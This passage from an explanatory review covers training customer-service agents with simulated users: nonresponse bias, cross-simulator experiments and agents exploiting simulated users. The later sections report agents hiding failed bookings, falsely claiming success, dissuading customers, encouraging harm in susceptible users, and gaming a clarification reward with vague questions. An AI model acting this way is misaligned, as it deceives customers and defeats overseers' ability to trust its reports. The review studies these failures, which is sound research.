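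These two percentages are not directly comparable, because one counts customers' answers and the other counts a model's predictions. Park and colleagues trained the network on roughly equal numbers of dissatisfied and other chats, which makes it more likely to predict dissatisfaction. Its published accuracy implies that it wrongly flags about 20% of satisfied customers and misses about 17% of dissatisfied ones. It would therefore classify about 33% of the customers who answered as dissatisfied, instead of 20.3%. Comparing that 33% with the 54.5% predicted for silent customers is fairer, and the gap is still large. If the network made errors at the same rates on silent customers, about 55% of them would actually be dissatisfied, because the two types of error would nearly cancel out.

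It is uncertain whether the error rates stay the same. Three people read 100 chats from silent customers and judged whether each customer was dissatisfied. Their majority judgment agreed only weakly with the network's predictions (a kappa of 0.296, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though they agreed considerably more with each other (0.508). The readers were also guessing, so the check can't establish what the customers thought.

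Hong and Potteiger found a gap in the same direction. GPT-4.1's scores averaged 3.62 out of 5 for customers who gave a rating and 2.91 for those who didn't. The same model scored both groups, so the averages are comparable in that respect, but its accuracy is known only for customers who gave ratings, who appear to be the happier ones. The conversations also included phone calls, while most of the ratings came from chats, so some of the gap may be due to the channel.

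### What correction can achieve

These studies also illustrate the main argument for predictors, which is that they can score every conversation, including those of customers who never answer surveys. Samsung had no survey responses for 84% of its chats before Park and colleagues applied a predictor. Imperfect estimates for all customers may be better than accurate ones for a small and unusual group.

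Statisticians also have methods for handling missing answers. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) mentions inverse-probability weighting, combined with a method that fills each gap with several plausible values. Weighting counts each answer as several customers, and as more of them the less likely that customer was to answer. In the example, each of the 120 resolved cases counts as 5 (1 ÷ 0.20) and each of the 20 unresolved ones as 20 (1 ÷ 0.05). This gives 600 and 400, and the estimate returns to 60%. A predictor trained with these weights would also lose its bias, but it would still have only 20 unresolved cases to learn from.

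The shop knows only that 140 of 1,000 customers answered, not the separate rates of 20% and 5%. It could estimate response rates from facts it has about everyone, such as the product or the length of the chat, but that wouldn't be enough if two customers with identical transcripts differ in how likely they are to answer because only one got the money. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) addresses this case, in which whether people answer depends on what they would say. In data from an American election survey, it uses respondents' ratings of the interview as a clue to how willing they were to take part. The correction was much larger for life satisfaction than for another question, so a shop couldn't rely on the size of the correction found in a different survey.

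A more direct method is to find out what happened to some of the silent customers. If the shop picked 100 of the 860 at random and checked their card refunds, it would find about 56 resolved cases. That rate implies about 480 resolved cases among all 860, and adding the 120 from the survey gives a total of about 600.

Combining such checks with the predictor's scores can give a more precise estimate than the checks alone. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) draws on prediction-powered inference, which takes the average prediction for everybody and corrects it by the average error in a verified random sample. If the predictor's average is 86% for all 1,000 conversations, and it is 26 points too high in the sample, the corrected estimate is 60%. This gives the shop a sound figure for its reports, but it doesn't improve the reward, because subtracting 26 points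 from every rollout would leave all the advantages in GRPO unchanged. To improve the training, the shop would have to learn which conversations the predictor overrates most, and keep checking as the new agent produces conversations unlike those in the archive.

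## Training experiments in which only the simulated user changes

A simulated user or a predictor can agree well with people on past conversations and still train a poor agent. The direct way to test a simulated user is to train several copies of one agent in the same way, each with a different simulated user, and then compare how well the copies perform with people. Few researchers have done this. Most test the copies with another model instead, which is cheaper but doesn't show whether the results would hold with people.

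### Flight bookings in 2005

In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained a flight-booking system with three simulated users. They estimated all three from 697 recorded conversations that 97 people had with four existing travel systems. The Bigram model chose each reply from a probability table based only on the system's last action. The Levin model allowed only replies that made sense after that action, so a question about the date led to a date, sometimes with extra details. The Pietquin model added a goal, a simple memory and a level of satisfaction.

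The system had to obtain and confirm four details: the two cities, the date and the time. To compare strategies, Schatzmann and colleagues gave 25 points for each detail obtained and another 25 for each one confirmed, and subtracted a point for every action the system took. With the Bigram model as the caller, the strategy trained with that model scored 129.9. The best of the four existing systems, which followed handwritten rules, had scored 108.2 with real callers. Researchers at the time usually tested a strategy only on the simulated user they had trained it with. When the Pietquin model played the caller instead, the Bigram-trained strategy scored 62.9. All three strategies, including the one trained with the Pietquin model, scored about the same when the Bigram model played the caller.

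The failure came from a behavior that only the Bigram model rewarded. The system would repeat a detail, as in "You're flying to London", without asking anything. Callers in the recordings had replied to turns that contained such statements, so the Bigram model replied even when a turn contained nothing else. The Pietquin model usually stayed silent if the detail was right, and the system wasted turn after turn waiting for confirmation.

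In all three user models, the simulated callers answered cooperatively however many questions they got, so swapping the models did not reveal this additional fault. Every learned strategy opened by asking for all four details at once. On average, the learned strategies asked for more than 90% of the missing details in each situation, while the existing systems asked for between 24% and 43%. Real callers would probably have hung up or given answers that the speech recognizer misunderstood.

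Schatzmann and colleagues tested the strategies against recorded conversations, not on people. They checked whether conversations had gone better when the old systems acted more like a learned strategy. Similarity to the Pietquin strategy had a correlation of 0.28 with the conversation's score, compared with 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for Bigram, which matches the ranking from the simulations. But the old systems asked for far fewer details at a time than the learned strategies did, so the recordings contain little evidence about how callers react to being asked for many details at once, which is the habit most likely to annoy them.

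People did take part in a later comparison, *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) by Shi, Qian and colleagues. The researchers built six simulated users that used different methods to plan and word their turns, then had people talk to the systems trained with these simulators. Both studies were done before developers could create a simulated user by writing a prompt.

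### Four simulated users, one assistant

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with language models. The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, and the simulated users were all versions of the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Each simulated user received a short summary of what the user wanted, but the assistant did not see this summary.

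The basic role-playing simulator used the prompt from CollabLLM, which tells the model to be vague at first, save effort and sometimes make mistakes. Three others started each conversation with a real person's opening message. One of them then used the same prompt, while another drew a persona at random, such as an impatient user or one who types carelessly. The third, the fine-tuned simulator, was trained to write the later messages on about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024.

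Everything else stayed the same. Conversations had at most five exchanges. Two judge models read the whole conversation and the summary of the user's aim, then scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The reward was the average of the two scores. Training used GRPO with five rollouts per task, and each assistant went through roughly 100,000 conversations.

Suh and colleagues gave all the rollouts in a GRPO group the same user persona. Otherwise, rewards within a group would differ partly because some users were impatient and others easygoing, and GRPO would credit those differences to the assistant's replies.

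They first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat that they had kept out of training. Each assistant read a real conversation up to the user's last message and wrote one reply. Three models that had not supplied the reward (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then voted on whether the reply met each item on a checklist written for that conversation. The win rate is the share of conversations in which an assistant met more items than its rival, with ties counted as half.

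| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 63.9% of direct comparisons against the one trained with basic role-play and 58.5% against the one trained with personas. Its share of items met was 7.9 points higher than that of the basic role-play assistant, but fine-tuning doesn't explain the whole gap, because real opening messages alone raised the share by 3.0 points.

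The margins of error, about 2.7 points on each win rate, account only for the choice of test conversations. Suh and colleagues trained each assistant once, so another run with the same simulated user might have produced a somewhat better or worse one. They repeated the comparison with an assistant half the size and found the same order. Before training, the smaller assistant met 33.5% of the items, and training raised this to 36.1%, 37.8%, 39.1% and 42.9%, in the order of the table.

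The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play was greatest in creative writing (12.9 points), conversations where the assistant plays a character (11.8) and editing (10.2). Math and coding showed no significant difference. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on tasks with a correct answer depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve them, which practice with a better simulated user won't change. Customer service falls in between, because there is a right answer to where the $80 for the broken grinder should go, but the agent may need to ask several questions to find out what happened.

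WildBench also favors the fine-tuned simulator, because the benchmark's requests come from the same population of users that the simulator had learned to imitate. A test with other people was therefore necessary.

### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant picked a topic from a list and wrote at least five messages. After each message, the participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose one and explained why. The conversation continued from the chosen reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

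The assistant trained with basic role-play won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained one (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so people did not detectably prefer it. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained with role-play (53.4% to 61.1%).

On WildBench, where models did the grading, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had a win rate of 63.9% against the one trained with the role-play simulator. This was the result across all kinds of request, and the advantage was largest in creative writing. When people used the two assistants for writing, the first assistant's win rate was 57.3%. Its lead over an even split was about half as large with people as with model graders, although the two tests used different tasks and defined a win differently.

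Participants often said this assistant's replies felt personal and took account of what they had said before, but some found them too long or too literary. They liked the role-play assistant's complete drafts and clean structure, though many found it stiff and said it used too many bullet points. People who wanted short replies liked the untrained assistant.

This is the strongest evidence that the choice of simulated user affects what people get from the trained assistant. But participants compared only the extremes. They never tried the assistants trained with real openings or personas, which had done better on WildBench than the one trained with basic role-play. The human result therefore can't show how much of the gain came from real opening messages and how much from the simulator's later messages.

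The side-by-side format would also understate the advantage of an assistant that is better at steering a whole conversation. Both assistants worked on the same conversation, including replies the other had written, so if one asked a good question and the participant chose it, both could use the answer.

That may be one reason the result differs from CollabLLM's. In the CollabLLM study, each participant used a single assistant, and those who used CollabLLM were more satisfied than those who used the original model, even though CollabLLM was also trained with a role-playing simulator. CollabLLM was larger than Suh and colleagues' assistant, and its reward took a reference text into account, while their judges only scored how helpful the conversation seemed. The two studies don't establish which of these differences mattered. Together they show that role-play training sometimes produces an assistant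 people prefer, so the 50.6% result should not be generalized to every system of this kind.

Applying the result to customer service requires further assumptions. The assistants had no tools, no company policy and no requests they should refuse, and participants lost nothing if a draft was poor. All the assistants had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and a more capable model might learn less from a simulated user or find the simulator's faults sooner. The reward came from judges' opinions, without a database check. Suh and colleagues also doubt that their fine-tuned simulator would work on τ-bench as it stands. It was trained to follow a one-line aim, but a simulated user in τ-bench must follow detailed instructions throughout a long conversation. People who need a booking changed also write differently from people chatting with ChatGPT.

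### Pairing each assistant with another's simulated user

Since tests with people are expensive, Suh and colleagues also repeated the swap from 2005. They paired every assistant with every simulated user, plus one not used in training. This extra simulator was also fine-tuned on WildChat, but on separate conversations, mostly with newer models. The two judges that had supplied the reward also scored these tests, and the table puts their scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

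| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
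| New fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with basic role-play scored 88.5 when tested with the same simulator, nearly level with the best assistant. With the fine-tuned simulator it scored 72.9, almost 10 points behind, a gap that a developer who tested it only with its training simulator would miss. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest with every simulator, including role-playing ones it had not encountered in training. Schatzmann and colleagues found the same asymmetry with probability tables two decades earlier.

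The drop from 88.5 to 72.9 overstates how much of the training gain was lost, because the fine-tuned simulator is harder to serve. Even the untrained assistant scored 7.6 points lower with it. A fairer measure is each trained assistant's gain over the untrained one with the same partner. The assistant trained with basic role-play gained 20.0 points with its own partner and 12.0 with the fine-tuned simulator, so about two fifths of its gain depended on the partner. The other assistant gained about the same with both (20.2 and 21.6 points).

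But the role-play training produced no gain with people, even though it produced a 12-point gain in the cross-simulator test. One possible reason is that the test changed the simulated user but kept the same judges. An assistant can learn to write what those two models score highly, such as complete drafts with tidy headings, and this would raise its score with any simulated user. The human tasks were also narrower, and the fine-tuned simulator may still be easier to please than a person. So a score that stays high with a different simulated user is better evidence than one that drops, but it can still be too high. A developer could change the judges as well, as Suh and colleagues did on WildBench, where the gain from basic role-play was small.

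They propose cross-simulator testing as a practical substitute for a test with people. It ranked the assistants in the same order as WildBench and favored the one that people preferred in the only pair of trained assistants they compared. However, it can find only faults that the simulated users don't share. The new fine-tuned simulator was built with the same method and the same kind of data as the first. If neither has learned how a customer behaves when her own money is at stake, both might accept store credit for the grinder, and swapping them would not reveal the problem. In 2005, the same limitation hid the fact that the strategies asked for everything at once.

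Suh and colleagues also compared how the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained with real openings and role-play performed as conversations got longer. When the role-playing simulator was the user, the difference between them stayed about the same regardless of length. When the fine-tuned simulator was the user, both did worse in longer conversations, and the role-play assistant declined faster. In the human study, the win rate of the fine-tuned simulator's assistant also tended to rise in later turns, although this trend is uncertain because there were so few comparisons per turn. Both patterns fit the idea that a simulator's faults matter more as a conversation moves away from what the assistant practiced in training.

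### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues also varied the size of the simulated user, replacing the Qwen2.5-14B model that role-played personas with models from the newer and more capable Qwen3 family. Assistants trained with the original simulator met 57.7% of the WildBench items, compared with 57.5% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 59.2% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Suh and colleagues conclude that larger role-playing simulators don't train better assistants, perhaps because a stronger model writes more fluently without writing more like a user, as Zhou and colleagues found on τ-bench.

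Suh and colleagues' own results are consistent with a small effect of simulator size. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 simulator beat the one trained with the 14-billion version 53.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, which just excludes an even result. This is also the cleanest comparison of size, because both simulators belong to the same generation of models.

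The fine-tuned simulators had a larger effect. Versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the items. The difference between the 7- and 14-billion versions was not statistically significant, but the assistant trained with the 32-billion version had a 56.8% win rate against the one trained with the 14-billion version. Even the 7-billion simulator produced a slightly higher-scoring assistant than role-play with a model more than four times its size. For a developer with access to real conversations, fine-tuning a small simulator therefore looks like a better use of resources than prompting a larger one.

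Only some measures of a simulator's resemblance to real users predicted how well it trained assistants. Suh and colleagues replayed real conversations, had each simulator write the next user message, and compared it with what the person had written. Simulators tended to train better assistants when their messages were closer in meaning to the real ones, had a similar spread of lengths, and ended conversations when the real users did. The role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation when the real user had. Similarity in average word length and use of capital letters did not predict better assistants. The study compared a handful of simulators of two main kinds, so these patterns may mostly reflect the difference between role-play and fine-tuning. They still suggest that a realism index should not count every feature of style equally.

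### Training without a simulated user

One comparison in the paper's appendix uses no simulated user. The assistant receives a real WildChat conversation, cut off after one of the user's messages, and writes the next reply, which the judges score immediately. No user responds to this reply, and an older OpenAI model wrote the earlier ones.

On WildBench, this simpler method did as well as the best simulator. The assistant met 61.0% of the items and had a 49.3% win rate against the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. It beat all three role-play assistants, with win rates between 57.3% and 63.0%. WildBench suits the method because it tests what the assistant had practiced, which is writing a single reply to a real conversation. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher with every simulated user, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100,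 but no people compared the two assistants.

In the main experiment, both successful methods gave the assistant many messages from real users, either directly or through a simulator that had learned from them, while basic role-play gave it none. The benefit may therefore come mostly from contact with real users' language, with practice in conversation adding a smaller amount. For a company with an archive of chats, training on the next reply is then the baseline that a simulated user has to beat. However, the answers missing from an archive may matter more in customer service than in writing a blog post.

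### A simulator calibrated to another model

Wang and colleagues, whose theorem bounds the harm from an unrealistic simulated user, tested their method on two tasks. The assistant either edited a document according to vague requests or helped a simulated student solve hard math problems. The assistant was Gemma-3-4B, and the simulated user was either a prompted Qwen2.5-7B or one that had undergone what they call calibration.

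The calibrated simulator is a small model trained to imitate a much larger one, Qwen3-235B, which played the user in 1,860 math conversations and 16,028 editing conversations. The paper nevertheless presents calibration as training on human conversations. No people took part in the final tests. Qwen3-235B again played the user and also judged whether the math answers were correct. A formula called BLEU scored the edited documents by how much their wording overlapped with a reference text.

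| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Math (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| On fixed conversations, without a simulated user | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| With the prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| With the calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

The clearest result is in editing, where the assistant trained with the prompted simulator did considerably worse than the untrained one. Its conversations also grew from about 2,500 tokens (pieces of words) to 4,000. Wang and colleagues report that prompted simulators tend to accept faulty work or give away the reference solution included in their instructions. Either behavior would let an assistant earn its reward without learning to edit, but the paper doesn't establish that either one caused the drop in performance.

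Calibration removed the damage, but training with the calibrated simulator beat training on fixed conversations by only 0.8 points, less than the variation between repeated runs. In math, the calibrated simulator's lead over the prompted one was about four of the 200 test problems, which could also be chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that interactive training beats training on fixed conversations. Their results support this for math, but for editing they support it only weakly, and only when the simulated user is calibrated.

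Qwen3-235B, which played the user in the final test, had also generated the fixed conversations, and the calibrated simulator had learned to imitate it. Wang and colleagues describe the test as independent of the training because a different model played the user, but only the assistant trained with the prompted simulator had practiced with a user unrelated to the one in the test. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to train with a simulated user that resembles the eventual one, which supports the theory. It does not measure whether calibration made the simulator more like people.

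Models also did the final evaluation of MIMESIS. Its coaching helped with all nine simulated users, so the agent is less likely to have merely adapted to one partner, but the evaluation would have missed a weakness common to all nine.

### The simulated user's own rating as the reward

In these experiments, the reward came from judges or from a comparison with a correct answer. Naous and colleagues varied the source of the reward as well as the simulated user. The reward came either from the simulated user's average rating during the conversation or from an outside judge, Qwen2.5-14B, which rated every reply. Three versions of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 played the user: a prompted one, one fine-tuned on people's messages alone, and one fine-tuned on messages together with thoughts and ratings. The assistant was Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smaller of the two models that Suh and colleagues had trained.

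A model again did the final grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the assistants' replies against the WildBench checklists.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Outside judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on messages | Outside judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned on messages, thoughts and ratings | Outside judge | 41.1% |
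| Fine-tuned on messages, thoughts and ratings | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

The simulated user's own ratings worked at least as well as the outside judge's, whether or not the simulator had been trained to rate. They also took less computation, because one model both played the user and gave the ratings. Training with the simulator that had learned to rate took less than half the computation of training with the judge. A smaller judge, closer in size to the simulated user, would also have saved computation, but training with one hardly improved the assistant in early trials.

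The trained assistants differ by only 1.7 points from worst to best, while each differs from the untrained assistant by at least 11 points. The published variation, up to about 1 point, comes from sampling each assistant's replies three times, so it doesn't include how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. It is fair to conclude that the simulator's ratings can replace this judge without a visible loss, but not that they are better.

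Naous and colleagues describe their results as consistent with those of Suh and colleagues. Both found that fine-tuning the simulator helped, but Naous and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. With an outside judge as the reward, fine-tuning their simulator on people's messages improved the assistant by 0.8 points over prompting the simulator. For the same assistant and benchmark, Suh and colleagues found a difference of 5.1 points between the fine-tuned simulator and role-play with real openings, the closest equivalent to prompting. Suh and colleagues' simulators were more than three times as large, and the judges differed between the studies in both training and testing. The benefit of fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on such details, so the larger figure is not a safe estimate for a new project.

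The reward and the final grade are also connected. The best simulator had learned from Gemini's thoughts and ratings, so an assistant trained on that simulator's rewards may have learned some of what Gemini rates highly. This could explain a lead of 1 point but not most of the improvement, because the prompted simulator had learned nothing from Gemini and its assistant still gained almost 12 points.

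The study used people's judgments only in a separate check on the conversations from SimulatorArena. The prompted simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the participants' ratings, and training the simulator on thoughts and ratings raised this to 0.38. Despite this considerable improvement, the assistants trained on the two sets of ratings met similar shares of the checklist items, 40.5% and 41.4%. Either the better ratings made little difference to what the assistant learned, or they improved something that people would have noticed but Gemini's checklist did not measure.

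## Experiments in which agents exploit simulated users

An agent can exploit a fault in a simulated user only if its replies affect how often the fault appears. For example, suppose a simulated customer believes that a refund is on its way whenever the agent sounds confident. If the reward depends on the customer's satisfaction, confident false claims earn a higher reward, and training makes them more common.

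Proving that an agent exploited a simulated user requires evidence of how the agent's behavior changed during training. For example, when Suh and colleagues changed the simulator, the assistant trained with basic role-play lost part of its gain, but we can't tell from the scores which replies were responsible. The table sorts exploits by the fault they use, with the broken grinder as the example.

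| Fault | How an agent could use it | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts wrong answers | It says the $80 is on its way without sending it | Documented, with simulated ratings as the reward |
| The user lets slip the hidden answer | It asks "anything else?" until the customer mentions her card | Documented in preliminary runs |
| The user ends the conversation too readily | It promises a refund so that the customer leaves before she can object | No documented case found |
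| The user's phrasing is predictable | It finds wording that gets a helpful answer from one particular simulator | Inferred from test scores |
| Praise or length moves the grader | It adds a long, warm apology | Documented, but not for a service agent |

### Bookings that never happened

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of a language model learning to exploit simulated users. They tested what an agent would learn if a company trained it on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users and rated the agent's replies. After each round, the researchers counted the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down, then trained the agent to make replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely. The agent was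 Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that had already had safety training.

One of their four environments resembles customer service. A customer asks the agent to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the customer can't see. Simulated customers tended to rate the agent poorly when it told them about the error. Within a few rounds of training, the agent learned to hide the error. Sometimes it said the booking had succeeded, and sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book. It also learned to talk customers out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

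The simulated ratings were plausible, because a real customer would also give her rating before she found out that she had no ticket. A reward based on the booking records would have been zero for both the false claim and the honest report, since neither produces a ticket.

Agents falsely claim success even without being trained on approval. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the system on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, false claims of success accounted for 75.8% of failures. An agent trained on approval would therefore often make false claims early in training, and good ratings could then reinforce them.

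*GAUGE* (2026) describes a case from τ²-bench in which a simulated customer wanted all of his pending T-shirt orders changed to purple. The agent made 12 of the 13 necessary tool calls correctly, but left one order unchanged and reported that everything was done. The conversation scored 7 out of 7 on two automatic satisfaction measures and 5.5 from a panel of people, but 0 on the database check. No training took place, so the case shows that satisfaction scores can miss a failure, but not that an agent learns to exploit this.

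Developers can screen for a cruder version of the fault. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), GPT-4o-mini plays a customer who knows how to solve her problem, for example by closing a refrigerator door that is slightly open, and must confirm when the agent has found the solution. The paper reports that the simulated user in a guessing game from the same set of tasks sometimes confirmed a wrong answer. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini check each success in a separate call and discarded the conversations it rejected. This precaution is sensible, but the checker may make some of the same mistakes as the customer because both use the same model.

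### When only a few users are susceptible

The other three environments in Williams and colleagues' study concern advice and opinions. In one, users tell a chatbot therapist that they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and give the chatbot a good rating if it encourages them. In another, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who try it have a good experience and rate later replies more highly. In the last, users ask political questions and reward agreement. In all three, training made the agent more likely to say what earned good ratings, including encouragement to use drugs or steal.

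In these runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy conversations, since many people value hearing difficult truths from a therapist. They therefore divided the users into susceptible ones, whose backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and independent ones, who gave sounder feedback.

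Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the agent learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify susceptible users from clues other than an explicit description of them as gullible.

The low percentage is only limited reassurance, because the agent can earn the highest reward only by treating the 2% differently from the other 98%. Honest feedback from the 98% teaches the agent how to answer them, but it corrects the agent's behavior towards the 2% only if the agent can't tell the two groups apart. The number of examples also matters more than the share, and 2% of 100,000 conversations is 2,000 examples.

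GRPO, which this experiment didn't use, would offer no protection either. A susceptible user's conversations would form their own group, and the manipulative reply would score above that group's average no matter how rare such users are.

A company would also struggle to notice the problem. If 2% of customers are susceptible, a random sample of 50 chats has a 36% chance of including none from susceptible customers. Williams and colleagues tested their trained agents on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The scores often barely changed, and with 2% susceptible users, the agent trained on therapy conversations scored no worse than it had before training. Reading the agent's reasoning may not help much. When prompted to reason before replying, an agent usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had included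 no such reasoning.

### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, in some runs as much as 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the agent's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. A developer relying on those benchmarks would have concluded that the remedy worked.

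The second remedy was to filter the training data with GPT-4o-mini, which removed harmful conversations however well the user had rated them. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one with written principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best.

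The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy conversations, it caught most of the harmful replies, but the agent still learned from borderline ones that passed. Users rated slightly encouraging replies above cautious ones, and the agent became more encouraging than any example it had trained on. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the agent from lying about the ticket, but the agent then learned to talk customers out of the booking, for example by asking about the weather in New York. The filter often missed this because such a question looks harmless on its own.

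Both failures occurred because the filter removed examples but left the ratings unchanged. Customers still rated honest reports of the error poorly, so any unfiltered alternative remained more attractive. A remedy would probably have to change the reward, for instance by giving credit for correctly reporting that the booking failed.

### Whether real customers are as gullible

An obvious objection is that Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made the simulated users reward harmful advice. They also describe one environment, in which harmful choices turn out well, as unrealistic. In most environments, Llama-3-8B supplied both the agent's replies and the ratings, so the agent was learning to please a copy of the model it started from.

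Later comparisons also suggest that simulated users are unusually easy to influence. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic than the models. The simulated users' sycophancy was high from their first response and kept rising, whereas real users' sycophancy rose only gradually. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues observed that simulated customers keep cooperating when the agent makes a mistake. An agent could therefore learn a tactic that works on simulated customers but fails with real ones.

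The objection is strongest for the therapy results, which depend on a user's character. It is much weaker for the booking results, because customers cannot see a failed tool call and so can be misled without being gullible. Most participants in Zhou and colleagues' study judged the agent successful in conversations that had failed the database check, although some of those checks were themselves wrong. The human panel in the T-shirt case was also fairly satisfied.

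The experiments show that this kind of training can select for deception, but estimating how often a deployed agent would lie requires data from real customers. In the experiments, the booking tool returned an error every time, so the agent had to choose between honesty and a good rating in every conversation. In a real shop, the tool might fail once in a hundred requests, and some customers would appreciate being told. The rate would also depend on whether the company trains on ratings at all and what else it rewards.

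No direct replication of the 2% experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Its results support the general mechanism with real people, although the evaluators were not customers and the models couldn't target individuals. A GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for flattering users is closer to the case of a live product.

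It is also uncertain whether newer methods would produce stronger results. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and they expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. But their conversations lasted only one or two turns. When they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the agent was not much more harmful.

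### Asking "anything else?"

An agent can exploit a simulated user's written goal if it earns reward for getting the user to reveal that goal. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem on τ-bench in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. After each tool call, the model could stay silent or ask the customer one question.

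The reward measured how much the answer helped the model predict the customer's hidden goal:

reward = average log-probability of the goal after the answer − average log-probability before it

The average is taken over the tokens in the written goal. In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for gray ones and pay with a gift card. Before the model asks anything, the average is −3.26, and staying silent earns a reward of 0. If the model asks the customer to confirm the exchange, she repeats what she has already said, the average falls to −3.32, and the reward is −0.05. If the model asks how she wants to pay, she gives the gift card number, the average rises to −2.62, and the reward is 0.65.

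This reward goes only to questions that produce new information about the true goal. In preliminary runs, the model soon learned to earn it by repeating vague questions, such as whether the customer would like to add anything. The simulated customer was cooperative and answered each one with the next part of its instructions. The model therefore earned high rewards without learning to work out what information was missing.

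Deng and colleagues solved this by instructing the simulated user to answer vague questions with a reply such as "No, that's all" and to reveal details only in response to specific, relevant questions. After training with this stricter user, the questioner raised the success rate of the agent it was helping from 15.4% to 17.8%, averaged over retail and airline tasks. Across five different agents, the average gain was 3.7%. Deng and colleagues don't report success rates for the runs with vague questions, so the harm done by the exploit is unknown.

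Whether the cooperative simulated customer was flawed depends on how real customers behave. A person who has forgotten to mention her gift card may well remember it when asked whether there is anything else. The stricter simulated user is also artificial, because it says "No, that's all" even when it has more to say. The original user was exploitable because it could keep answering from a complete written list, whereas the people in Chang and colleagues' study often left out details their problem required.

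A task score usually won't reveal that a simulated user gives away information too early. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested different simulated users with the same agent, GPT-5.5. Revealing information too early was the most common failure, with 480 cases, but the agent's pass rate was only 4 percentage points lower when it occurred. The pass rate was about 52 points lower in the 134 cases where the simulated user departed from its goal.

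The small difference also suggests that a strong agent gains little from early disclosure, since it would have obtained the information anyway. Deng and colleagues' questioner was much weaker and was rewarded for the information itself. An agent rewarded only for the final state of the database has less reason to look for such leaks, unless it often fails because it doesn't know what to ask.

### Customers who leave too early

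Simulated users also end conversations too early. On τ²-bench, a simulated customer may approve an action and end the conversation in the same message, before the agent has carried it out. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) rewrote the customer's instructions to prevent this, requiring the customer to stay until the agent had reported the result and answered all of the customer's questions.

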